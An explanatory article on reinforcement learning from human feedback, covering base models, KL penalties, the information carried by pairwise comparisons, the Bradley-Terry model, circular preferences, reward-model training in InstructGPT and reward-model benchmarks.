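# Reinforcement learning from human comparisons: why a little preference data makes a language model much more useful

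## Base models, assistants and training from feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second network learns to predict their picks, and the trainers then adjust the language model to give answers that this network scores highly. Researchers first developed the method for simple simulated robots and Atari games, and from 2019 applied it to narrow writing tasks such as summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then applied it to the full mix of requests that customers send to a language model. The result was InstructGPT, a tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-3. Human judges preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network)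 to those of the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion.

### What a base model does

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Developers split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train a neural network to predict each token from the ones before it. The network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which contains about 128,000 tokens in a current model such as DeepSeek-V4. Training adjusts the network's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Developers call this stage pretraining and run it on an enormous body of web pages, scientific papers and program code.

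A user gives the finished model a prompt, which is text to continue. Software draws one token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats. The result is a likely continuation of a document that opens with the prompt, and nothing in this procedure marks the prompt as a request.

A prompt that OpenAI published with the InstructGPT release shows the difference: "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) shows that GPT-3 continued it with four similar requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. InstructGPT replied that people went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back to earth. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios in *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was guessing the pattern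 as if the prompt came from a random web page. On a web page, a line like that could easily belong to a list of exercises, so GPT-3's output was a good prediction, though useless to the person who typed the prompt.

OpenAI chose that example to make a point, and a base model does not always miss so badly. A user can write the prompt so that the wanted answer is also the likely continuation, for instance by putting a few questions and their answers before the real question (few-shot prompting). Ouyang and colleagues noted that GPT-3 could summarise code or answer questions about it, but that it needed more careful prompting than InstructGPT and did not usually follow plain instructions about code. So part of the trouble with a base model is how much work the user has to do to get an answer. An assistant, here, is a model that treats the prompt as a request without that work.

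### Policies, rewards and win rates

RLHF borrowed its vocabulary from reinforcement learning. The central term is "policy", which means the language model seen as a rule that gives each possible answer to a prompt a probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 in turn, the whole answer has a probability of 0.36. Because software draws the tokens at random, the same policy can return a good answer on one draw and a poor one on the next. Trainers can therefore use a single model to produce two answers for a person to compare.

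There are two main ways to change a policy after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trainers collect written examples of good answers and train the model to predict them token by token, as in pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the answers itself, and each answer receives a reward, a number that measures how good it was. The update then makes high-reward answers more probable and low-reward answers less probable. Sharon Zhou, in a 2026 series of articles on these techniques, describes supervised fine-tuning as learning by imitation and reinforcement learning as learning by experiment and feedback. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't require anyone to write good answers, but it does require something that can score them, and it can only reinforce answers that the policy sometimes produces.

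Trainers usually want to raise the reward without moving the policy too far from the starting model, and they usually measure that distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For example, a prompt might have only two possible answers, A and B. The starting model gives each of them 50 per cent, and after some training the policy gives A 90 per cent and B 10 per cent. For each answer, the calculation takes the natural logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. The divergence is the average of these logarithms, weighted by the new probabilities, which here is about 0.37. It would be zero if the probabilities had not changed, and 0.69 if the policy had dropped B altogether.

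Now suppose the starting model had given A only 1 per cent. Bringing A up to 50 per cent then produces a divergence of about 1.61, more than twice the figure for abandoning B in the first case. A policy therefore diverges less by settling on an answer that the starting model already gave often than by taking up one that it hardly ever gave. During reinforcement learning, the trainers subtract some multiple of the divergence from the reward. This subtraction is called the KL penalty, and *Training Pipeline*, a set of course slides from Calvin University, explains it as a limit on how much the model can drift.

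The most common measure of success is the win rate, which is the share of prompts on which judges prefer one model's answer to another's. A win rate of 50 per cent means that the judges have no overall preference. The number depends on the opponent, the prompts and the judges, and it doesn't measure how much better the winning answers were. A high win rate shows that people preferred the model's answers, but not that the model can solve problems it couldn't solve before, because an answer can win just by being laid out more clearly. Testing whether a model has become better at mathematics requires counting its correct solutions.

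### The three stages

RLHF, as Ouyang and colleagues used it, starts from a base model and has three stages. First, labellers (the people hired to produce the data) write demonstrations, which are good answers to a collection of prompts, and the trainers fine-tune the base model on these. Next, the fine-tuned model generates several answers to each of a larger set of prompts, labellers rank them, and the trainers fit a reward model to the rankings. The reward model is a network that gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, the fine-tuned model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty trains the model to produce answers that score higher.

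The reward model replaces the labellers in that last stage, so the trainers can score as many answers as they can generate. Ouyang and colleagues point out that the second and third stages can alternate, with labellers comparing answers from the newest policy and the trainers fitting a new reward model to those comparisons. In their own work, though, most comparisons were of answers from the supervised models. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches the three stages as the standard pipeline, but adds that developers of production systems rarely run it only once, because they keep revising the preference data, the reward models and the safety policies.

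### A small amount of data with a large effect

Pretraining uses far more data than training on human comparisons. DeepSeek pretrained the larger of its two V4 models on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the highest band on the form that European law requires. Collections of human comparisons range from thousands to millions. InstructGPT's reward model had rankings for about 33,000 prompts. If each prompt came with 1,000 tokens of answers, the whole set would total 33 million tokens, a millionth of DeepSeek's pretraining text. This comparison is only rough, because the two models are four years apart and the 1,000 is a guess.

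Even all the training after pretraining combined is much smaller than pretraining. OpenAI said InstructGPT's additional training used less than 2 per cent of the computation and data used in pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) collects figures for recent open models. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens and later trained on 45 billion, and SmolLM3 was pretrained on 8 trillion and later trained on 37.5 billion. In both cases the later training used less than 1 per cent as many tokens as pretraining, and human comparisons could make up only part of it.

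Yet this is the part of training that users notice. Almost nobody could use a language model before it, as Zhou wrote in the opening article of the O'Reilly series, and the technology then became a product for about a billion people. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, answers became direct, conversational, concise and helpful around the time of ChatGPT, and people could use the product every day.

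Zhou is writing about post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after pretraining, including supervised fine-tuning and newer methods for teaching step-by-step reasoning. A model can stop answering questions with more questions after seeing demonstrations alone. InstructGPT was trained on both demonstrations and comparisons, so the moon-landing example cannot show what the comparisons contributed. It is still puzzling that training on comparisons made people like the answers much more, because labellers' preferences between pairs of answers contain very little information about the moon or anything else a user might ask about.

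### Human comparisons in 2026

Human preference is now one of several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two others. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, the check supplies the reward. For open-ended tasks, developers can write a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, and have another language model grade each answer against it. Reinforcement learning on these two kinds of reward is now a standard stage of training, according to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026). Josh McGrath of OpenAI said in an interview for Latent Space's *[State of Post-Training] From GPT-4.1 to 5.1* that training on human feedback and training on checkable rewards belong to the same family of methods and differ in the data they use.

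NVIDIA's open models show how training is now divided between checkable rewards and human preferences. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), released in April, describes reinforcement learning on checkable tasks as the primary stage. This came first, followed by a separate stage for software engineering and then RLHF to improve instruction-following, robustness and what NVIDIA calls "overall interaction quality". In October, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reported that the larger model still used RLHF, while the smaller one, Lightning, was trained only with supervised fine-tuning and checkable rewards.

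Developers now also use the name RLHF when nobody has collected new human judgements for the model. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a stage called RLHF that used an existing public reward model. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, a well-known preference dataset, but the developers did not train on its human labels. Olmo 3 has a preference stage of about 260,000 pairs. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), its developers labelled 125,000 of them by counting a large model's answer as better than a small model's, and another 125,000 by using GPT-4.1's judgements. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) stayed closer to the original idea. NVIDIA trained its reward model on existing preference collections, including part of a public set of 140,000 human votes, and on synthetic safety data.

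The leading closed laboratories publish much less about this. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 confirms that the company still engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It describes the aim of post-training as an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in Claude's constitution, which Anthropic wrote, so the workers' preferences are at most one of the influences on the result. OpenAI lists data that its vendors and experienced professionals created for GPT-6 Astra, and synthetic data from its own earlier models, but does not say how much of either consists of comparisons. Human comparisons are therefore still used at the frontier, but outsiders cannot tell how much of a current model's behaviour depends on them. The clearest evidence on what a given number of human judgements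 can do comes from older, more open experiments such as InstructGPT.

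## What a single comparison tells the trainer

A comparison consists of a prompt, two answers to it and one person's choice between them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), an early paper on robots and Atari games, used the same format, but its labellers compared video clips one or two seconds long. If a labeller picked one clip, that clip got a full vote. If the labeller called the two equally good, each got half a vote. The trainers left out pairs that the labeller could not compare. The labeller did not give a reason or indicate how much better the winner was.

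### Other kinds of feedback

A labeller can also rate a single answer on a scale, rank several answers, correct a faulty answer, or write a demonstration. A rating should show how good an answer is, not only whether it beats another. A ranking combines several comparisons. A correction shows where an answer went wrong and how to fix it. A demonstration supplies every word of an acceptable answer, but no example of what to avoid.

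Labellers take less time to compare summaries than to write them. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), they spent an average of 61.5 seconds on a comparison, 182.5 on a written critique and 195.5 on an ideal summary. How much time a comparison saves depends on how much the labeller has to read. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), labellers took about 2.5 minutes to read a passage, then 4 minutes to write a summary or 1.5 minutes to compare two, for a total of 6.5 minutes per summary or 4 per comparison. When they made three comparisons per passage, the time fell to about 1.8 minutes per comparison.

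The same work estimates that a comparison contains less than 1 bit of information and a demonstration potentially thousands, so a demonstration provides far more information per minute. But most of those bits only specify the exact wording, and another wording would often have been just as good.

Comparing long answers is slow too. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) found that labellers took an average of 419 seconds to compare two long answers about a source document. Also marking the passages they liked or disliked, with reasons, raised the total to only 455 seconds, because they had to read everything closely anyway. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages, and the researchers trained one model to prefer each rewrite to the version before it and another on the plain comparisons. Human judges put the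 model trained on rewrites 169 Elo points ahead, a win rate of about 73 per cent. The experiment used only 277 annotated answers, and the 95 per cent interval for the lead runs from 4 to 247 points. Still, a bare choice seems to leave out much of what the labeller noticed.

### Why private scales spoil ratings

People use rating scales differently. When several people rated images for *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), their average scores on a five-point scale ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One gave a 1 or a 5 only 10 per cent of the time, and another 81 per cent.

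Suppose a strict labeller would give a good answer 3 and a poor one 2, while a lenient labeller would give them 5 and 4. If the strict labeller rates only the good answer and the lenient one rates only the poor answer, the poor answer scores higher, 4 to 3. If either labeller compares both answers, the good one wins. Differences between labellers' scales don't affect a comparison as long as each labeller gives higher numbers to better answers. Trainers could try to correct the ratings by subtracting each labeller's average, but that requires many ratings per labeller, and it misleads if some labellers received worse answers. According to *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017), a person's scale can also shift substantially when they repeat an experiment on another day.

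Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested whether ratings, once turned into an order, contain everything that direct comparisons do. They used seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and randomly assigned each task's 100 participants either to enter numbers or to choose between two items. They then converted each person's numbers into choices and counted the errors. Two of the tasks, rating advertising taglines and search results, had no correct answer, so for those they counted disagreements between people.

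| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
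| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing produced fewer errors than giving numbers in all seven cases. Differences between people's scales can't explain this, because the researchers only converted pairs of numbers into comparisons when both came from the same person. Coming up with a number therefore seems to add errors of its own. But the margin was smallest for the taglines, which are probably the closest of the seven to a language model's answers.

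The evidence on speed is weaker. In the Mechanical Turk tasks, people who compared entered one answer per pair, which explains some of the time they saved. Raters of animated gestures in *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) finished a page of pairs about 6 seconds faster than a page of ratings. The eight participants in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) were not significantly faster at comparing, which required about twice as much reading.

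The better reason to use comparisons is consistency, which was the main reason Christiano and colleagues gave. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that the experimenters first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but found it hard to gauge how well a labeller was doing. However, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that comparisons give more accurate estimates than the same number of scores only if they are sufficiently less noisy.

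Trainers also cannot treat ratings and comparisons as interchangeable. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) converted ratings into rankings and checked them against direct choices between the same answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) summarises the result as significant disagreement between the two, for both human and AI annotators.

### The Bradley-Terry model

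To get from choices to scores, trainers need an assumption about how a choice depends on quality. They usually take one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score r, and the probability that a labeller picks A over B is

P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have equal scores, labellers should pick each one 50 per cent of the time. They should pick the higher-scoring answer 73 per cent of the time if the gap is 1 point, 88 per cent if it is 2 and 95 per cent if it is 3. The trainers look for the scores that make the labellers' recorded choices most probable. Because gaps add up, the scores also predict choices that nobody has made. If labellers pick A over B 73 per cent of the time, and B over C equally often, A must be 2 points above C, and labellers should pick A over C 88 per cent of the time.

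In this formula, the chance of an error approaches zero as the gap grows. Real labellers sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that labellers chose at random 10 per cent of the time. With that change, a gap of 1 gives a 71 per cent chance that the labeller picks the higher-scoring option, and no gap gives more than 95 per cent.

Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the scale. Adding 10 to every score leaves the gaps between scores unchanged, and therefore the probabilities too. Two excellent answers can produce the same data as two terrible ones, so no particular score means "good enough". Ouyang and colleagues set the zero themselves by shifting the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged 0. Labellers also compare only answers to the same prompt, so the scores for each prompt could be shifted separately without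 changing the probabilities. Strictly, the comparisons don't show whether the best answer to a legal question is better than the worst answer to a request for a joke.

Even a correct gap measures how reliably people prefer one answer, which can differ from how much the difference matters to them. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare removing an obvious spelling mistake with removing dangerous medical advice. Nearly everybody would choose the improved answer in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model gives the two improvements about the same value. Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers how much they would pay for the better answer, and collected over 25,000 judgements. The labellers reported that this took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than a plain choice. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56 per cent less squared error than a model trained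 on choices alone. The first model had the advantage of being tested on the same kind of data it was trained on, but the result does show that the amounts were more than noise.

### Bits per label

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when yes and no were equally likely beforehand. A comparison without ties therefore carries at most 1 bit. It carries less if the trainer could have guessed the result. If one answer already had a 90 per cent chance of winning, learning the winner provides 0.47 bit on average. For this reason, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, treat pairs with a chance near 50 per cent as the most informative. This is right only if the chance is near 50 per cent because the trainer doesn't yet know which answer labellers prefer. If labellers are choosing at random, the result is just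 as unpredictable, but the trainer learns almost nothing about the answers from it.

Real labels are noisy, and the rate at which labellers agree gives an idea of how noisy. The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time. Suppose that every pair has one answer that is better by a common standard, that each labeller independently picks it with the same probability p, and that the trainer has no idea beforehand which one it is. Two labellers agree when both pick the better answer or both miss it, so

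p² + (1 − p)² = 0.726

which makes p about 0.84. After the trainer sees one label, the remaining uncertainty is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), or about 0.64 bit. The label has supplied the other 0.36. A separate group of labellers, whom Ouyang and colleagues hired without a screening test, agreed 77.3 per cent of the time, which by the same calculation gives 0.44 bit.

In practice, p varies from pair to pair. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites an earlier project on summaries in which researchers agreed on about 65 per cent of the hardest pairs and 80 per cent of the easiest. Those rates correspond to 0.23 and 0.49 bit per label. After discussion, agreement rose to about 95 per cent, so the researchers could usually find a common answer. In the most extreme case, InstructGPT's labellers might have been certain about 45 per cent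 of the pairs and tossed a coin for the rest. Agreement would still be 72.6 per cent, but the average label would carry 0.45 bit for a trainer who could tell the clear pairs from the others.

Majority votes offer a way to check the estimate of 0.36 bit. A vote among three labellers should be more accurate than one opinion if p is the same for every pair, but no better if labellers guess at random on the hard pairs. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the source of the summary data, reports that labellers agreed with each other 72 per cent of the time, and that taking the majority of three raised their agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. If p were constant, we would expect 78 per cent, assuming researchers are as reliable as labellers. So 0.36 bit is a reasonable but rough estimate.

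Some of this noise comes from people disagreeing with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and chose the same answer in 51 of them, or 68 per cent. They made the same choice in 73.9 per cent of cases where their first preference was strong and 58.6 per cent where it was slight. The sample is small and the answers were personalised, but these people agreed with their earlier choices no more often than InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another.

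Ouyang and colleagues saved labelling time by asking for rankings of four to nine answers. Four answers have 24 possible orders, so a ranking of them carries at most log₂ 24, or 4.6 bits. Nine answers have 362,880 possible orders, for a maximum of 18.5 bits. The short ranking yields 6 pairs and the long one 36, but these pairs are not independent labels, because if A ranks above B and B above C, then A must rank above C. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they treated all the pairs from each prompt as a single training example.

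Sorting experiments show the same redundancy. In *Decreasing Annotation Burden of Pairwise Comparisons with Human-in-the-Loop Sorting* (2022), annotators put 50 medical images in order with 206 and 211 comparisons instead of all 1,225, and agreed with each other slightly better than when they judged every pair. A full order of 50 items contains 214 bits. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface for comparing groups of robot movements. People using it recorded 86.7 per cent more preferences than with single pairs, but the extra preferences need not contain 86.7 per cent more information.

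These limits also cap the information in InstructGPT's whole comparison set. If each of its 33,000 prompts had one error-free ranking of nine answers, the rankings would contain about 610,000 bits, or 76 kilobytes.

### Opposed groups and circular preferences

The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a single score for all users. Suppose half the users firmly prefer a short answer and half firmly prefer a long one. Their choices split evenly, so both answers get the same score, as they would if nobody had a preference. If 60 per cent firmly prefer the short answer, its score is 0.41 higher. The difference would be the same if every user leaned slightly towards short answers and picked them 60 per cent of the time. One choice per person cannot distinguish these cases, but asking the same people again could, because those with firm preferences would make the same choice again.

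With three groups of people, majority preferences can form a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) uses the classic example, the Condorcet paradox. A third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. If labellers compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives every answer the same score, so it predicts an even split on each pair when the true split is 67 to 33. If they compare only A with B and B with C, the scores fit those pairs perfectly but predict that 80 per cent of people will prefer A to C, when only 33 per cent do.

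Liu and colleagues prove that scores can reproduce the majority's preferences exactly when those preferences don't form a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. In a simulation with three answers, which randomly drew the share of people holding each of the six possible rankings, about 6 per cent of the draws produced a circle. Liu and colleagues also prove that at least one circle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows, provided that people's rankings are partly random and no answer is overwhelmingly better than the rest. That result doesn't show how much the circles matter, because wrong scores do little harm if the circles only involve answers of nearly equal quality.

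Circular preferences seem to be rare within one person. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* cites analyses of several human and animal datasets that found relatively few. Random errors can also make consistent preferences look circular. If a labeller has a clear order in mind but picks the better answer in each pair only 84 per cent of the time, about 14 per cent of triples will look circular. In a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) objected to an index of circularity that was not based on any model of choice. They reclassified the participants using models that allow for this kind of variation.

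Researchers have built replacements that can represent circular preferences. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes a model that gives each answer several numbers instead of one, and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) separates preferences into an ordered part and a circular part. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) mixes several Bradley-Terry orderings, though its data are language models' preferences. Without a single score to maximize, trainers also need a different goal for the policy. One option is to train it so that no other policy's answers would beat its own more than half the time. In the Condorcet example, such a policy gives each of the three answers a third of the time.

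## How a reward model generalises from comparisons

Most trainers accept the limits of a single score per answer. They need a function that takes any prompt and answer and returns a number, because during reinforcement learning the policy will write answers that labellers never compared.

### Turning a language model into a scorer

At each token of a text, the last layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, usually a few thousand, called the hidden state. An output layer turns this list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores give the probabilities of the next token. To make a reward model, trainers replace that output layer with one that returns a single number. In the usual design, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, the network processes the prompt and answer together. The new layer then takes a weighted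 sum of the numbers in the hidden state at the last token, by which point the network has processed the whole answer. The new layer has only a few thousand weights, and the rest of the network comes from the language model.

For each comparison, training reduces the loss

−log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

The sigmoid is the probability of the labeller's actual choice under the Bradley-Terry model, so the loss falls as the network's scores make that choice more likely.

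A toy example shows one step of training. Suppose the hidden state has just two numbers, one for how relevant the answer is and one for how long it is. (Real hidden states are much harder to interpret.) Both weights start at 1, so an answer's score is its relevance plus its length. After each comparison, a weight changes by

step size × (1 − predicted chance of the labeller's choice) × (feature of preferred answer − feature of rejected answer)

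The table applies this rule to two separate pairs, with a step size of 0.1 and the same starting weights.

| | Pair scored correctly | Pair scored wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | relevance 2, length 1, score 3 | relevance 1, length 0, score 1 |
| Rejected answer | relevance 0, length 1, score 1 | relevance 0, length 3, score 3 |
| Predicted chance of the labeller's choice | 88% | 12% |
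| Loss | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| New weights (relevance, length) | 1.02, 1.00 | 1.09, 0.74 |
| Predicted chance after the step | 89% | 25% |

The first pair changes almost nothing, because the model already gave the labeller's preferred answer the higher score. The second pair raises the weight on relevance and lowers the weight on length, because the labeller rejected a long, irrelevant answer.

Even a correctly scored pair pushes the scores slightly further apart. If 100 labellers judge the pair and 88 make the same choice, the pushes balance at a gap of 2 points, where 88 pushes of strength 0.12 in one direction cancel 12 of strength 0.88 in the other. If only one person judges it, there is no opposing choice to limit the gap, and the network can overfit by memorising the pair and continuing to widen the gap.

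The new weights also apply to answers that nobody has compared. Suppose two answers to an unrelated request have relevance 2 and length 0, and relevance 0 and length 2. Both scored 2 before the second pair's update, and now they score 2.18 and 1.47. The predicted chance that a labeller picks the relevant one has risen from 50 to 67 per cent. In practice trainers usually adjust the layers underneath too, but a comparison still changes the scores of all answers that share the features on which the pair differed.

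### Why so few comparisons are enough

The toy network started with a feature for relevance. A network with random weights would have to learn to read before it could judge whether an answer was relevant, and tens of thousands of comparisons could hardly teach it that. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) concludes that, with so little human feedback, trainers must make extensive use of the pretrained model. The first reason RLHF needs so few labels is that pretraining has already produced features that track the topic, tone and content of a text, so the reward model only has to learn from the comparisons which of them people favour.

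Experiments that leave the language model unchanged and train only the new layer show how few labels this can take. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, which had to judge whether an answer to a science question met a given criterion. With labels for 50 questions, or about 750 verdicts, the layer scored 0.767 on macro-F1, a measure on which 1 is perfect. Twenty times as many questions raised this only to 0.834. When the researchers asked the same model for its verdict in words, it scored 0.443, so the hidden states contained much more information about the quality of an answer than the model's replies showed.

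Those labels were GPT-4o's verdicts on specific criteria, which are easier to predict than people's overall preferences. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, tried the same approach on human choices between chatbot replies, using an unchanged 2.6-billion-parameter model. A linear layer picked the preferred reply 61.5 per cent of the time and a small nonlinear network 64.9 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Noise in the human labels accounts for some of the errors, but features from pretraining probably need some adjustment before they predict general preferences well.

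The most direct test of whether inherited features help used a game-playing agent. *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (2024) compares reward models built on a trained agent's internal representations with ones built on random projections of the same observations. The trained representations gave higher accuracy at every number of comparisons tested. For language models, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tried to reduce the number of human comparisons needed by adding an earlier stage of preference training.

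During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores answers in place of the labellers, so Ouyang and colleagues needed no human labels for the about 31,000 customer prompts used at that stage. Each policy generated 256,000 answers during training, and the reward model scored them all. A person who spent one minute on each answer would need more than 4,000 hours. The researchers also used the same reward model for all three sizes of policy.

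### What else the reward model inherits

The starting model's strengths and weaknesses carry over to the reward model as well. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, trained reward models from several language models on the same sets of comparisons. Qwen models are known for being good at mathematics, and the reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models in that subject.

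A reward model also inherits values from the pretrained model it is built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. When asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the one built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest. The researchers then trained their own pairs of reward models. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference between Gemma and Llama narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons, which still did not close the gap between either model and a third family, Qwen.

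These tests used one-word answers, and a preference for "Freedom" may not matter much when the reward model is scoring a recipe. But when the comparisons don't cover a question, the score depends largely on the starting model. A small dataset is enough only because pretraining supplies the rest, including preferences that no labeller expressed.

### How InstructGPT's reward model was trained

Ouyang and colleagues had rankings for 33,207 training prompts, about 26,600 written by customers and the rest by labellers. Shuffling the pairs caused overfitting because each answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so the network trained on the same text up to eight times in one pass. They instead kept the pairs from each prompt together, ran each answer through the network once to get its score, used the scores to compute the loss for every pair, and averaged the losses. This also took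 much less computation.

Each update used 64 prompts, or up to 2,304 pairs. The researchers went through the data only once, in about 520 updates. More passes quickly made the predictions on new comparisons worse. Many developers still train for only one pass. *RLBFF* (2025) does so for its Bradley-Terry models because such models are known to overfit. But of the 18 best reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, eight were trained on two passes through the data.

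The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when the policy had 175 billion. A larger one could predict the labellers' choices slightly better, but its training was less stable, and using it would have made reinforcement learning take much more compute. The final version started from a GPT-3 fine-tuned on public language datasets, but the researchers got similar results when they started from plain GPT-3 or from the model trained on demonstrations. So the useful features seem to have come mostly from pretraining.

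### Accuracy and the limit that labellers set

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the reward model had learned only the habits of particular people. They divided their labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been left out. The reward models predicted 72.4 per cent of choices by labellers whose rankings they had trained on, and 69.6 per cent of choices by the others. The small drop suggests that most of what the models learned was common to all the labellers. But the company had selected these people partly for agreeing with its researchers, so the test doesn't show how well the models would predict the public's choices.

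The reward model's accuracy of 72.4 per cent nearly matches the 72.6 per cent rate at which the labellers agreed with each other. When two labellers disagree about a pair, no prediction can match both, so disagreement limits the accuracy that any reward model can reach.

The limit on how many labels a reward model can match depends on how the labellers' disagreements are spread across pairs. If every labeller picks the better answer 84 per cent of the time on every pair, as in the earlier estimate, a perfect reward model would match 84 per cent of the labels. It would match more than another labeller would, because it makes no random mistakes. On this assumption, InstructGPT's reward model picked the better answer about 83 per cent of the time for familiar labellers, about as often as a labeller would. At the other extreme, labellers are certain about some pairs and choose at random on the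 rest. The limit would then be 72.6 per cent, because random choices can't be predicted, and the reward model had practically reached it. The true limit lies between these two figures.

### Benchmarks for reward models

Developers now usually compare reward models on public benchmarks. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) uses six: RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, JudgeBench, and the two parts of Preference Proxy Evaluations, which cover human preferences and objective correctness.

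RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, and for most of them the reward model must give its highest score to the one good answer out of four. Random guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. These prompts test factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and obeying precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u". The sixth category contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. For these, the reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without scoring red much higher than green. The best model in the June 2025 paper, made by Skywork, averaged 84.1 per cent but scored only 66.3 on precise instructions. A related model, which supplied the rewards for *Rufus-Air*, averaged 78.4.

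These benchmark scores predict well how a reward model will perform in one use, best-of-N sampling, in which a policy writes several answers and the user gets the one the reward model rates highest. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on sets of 16 answers and found a correlation of 0.87 between the models' benchmark scores and the quality of the answers they selected.

Benchmark scores predict the results of reinforcement learning much less well. The same researchers trained a policy with each of 17 reward models. The policy started with an average of 54.1 on nine tests, and reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 raised that average to about 60. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved it. Earlier papers reported similar results. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found only a weak positive correlation between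 accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy, and *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) even reports a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and training results among the top models.

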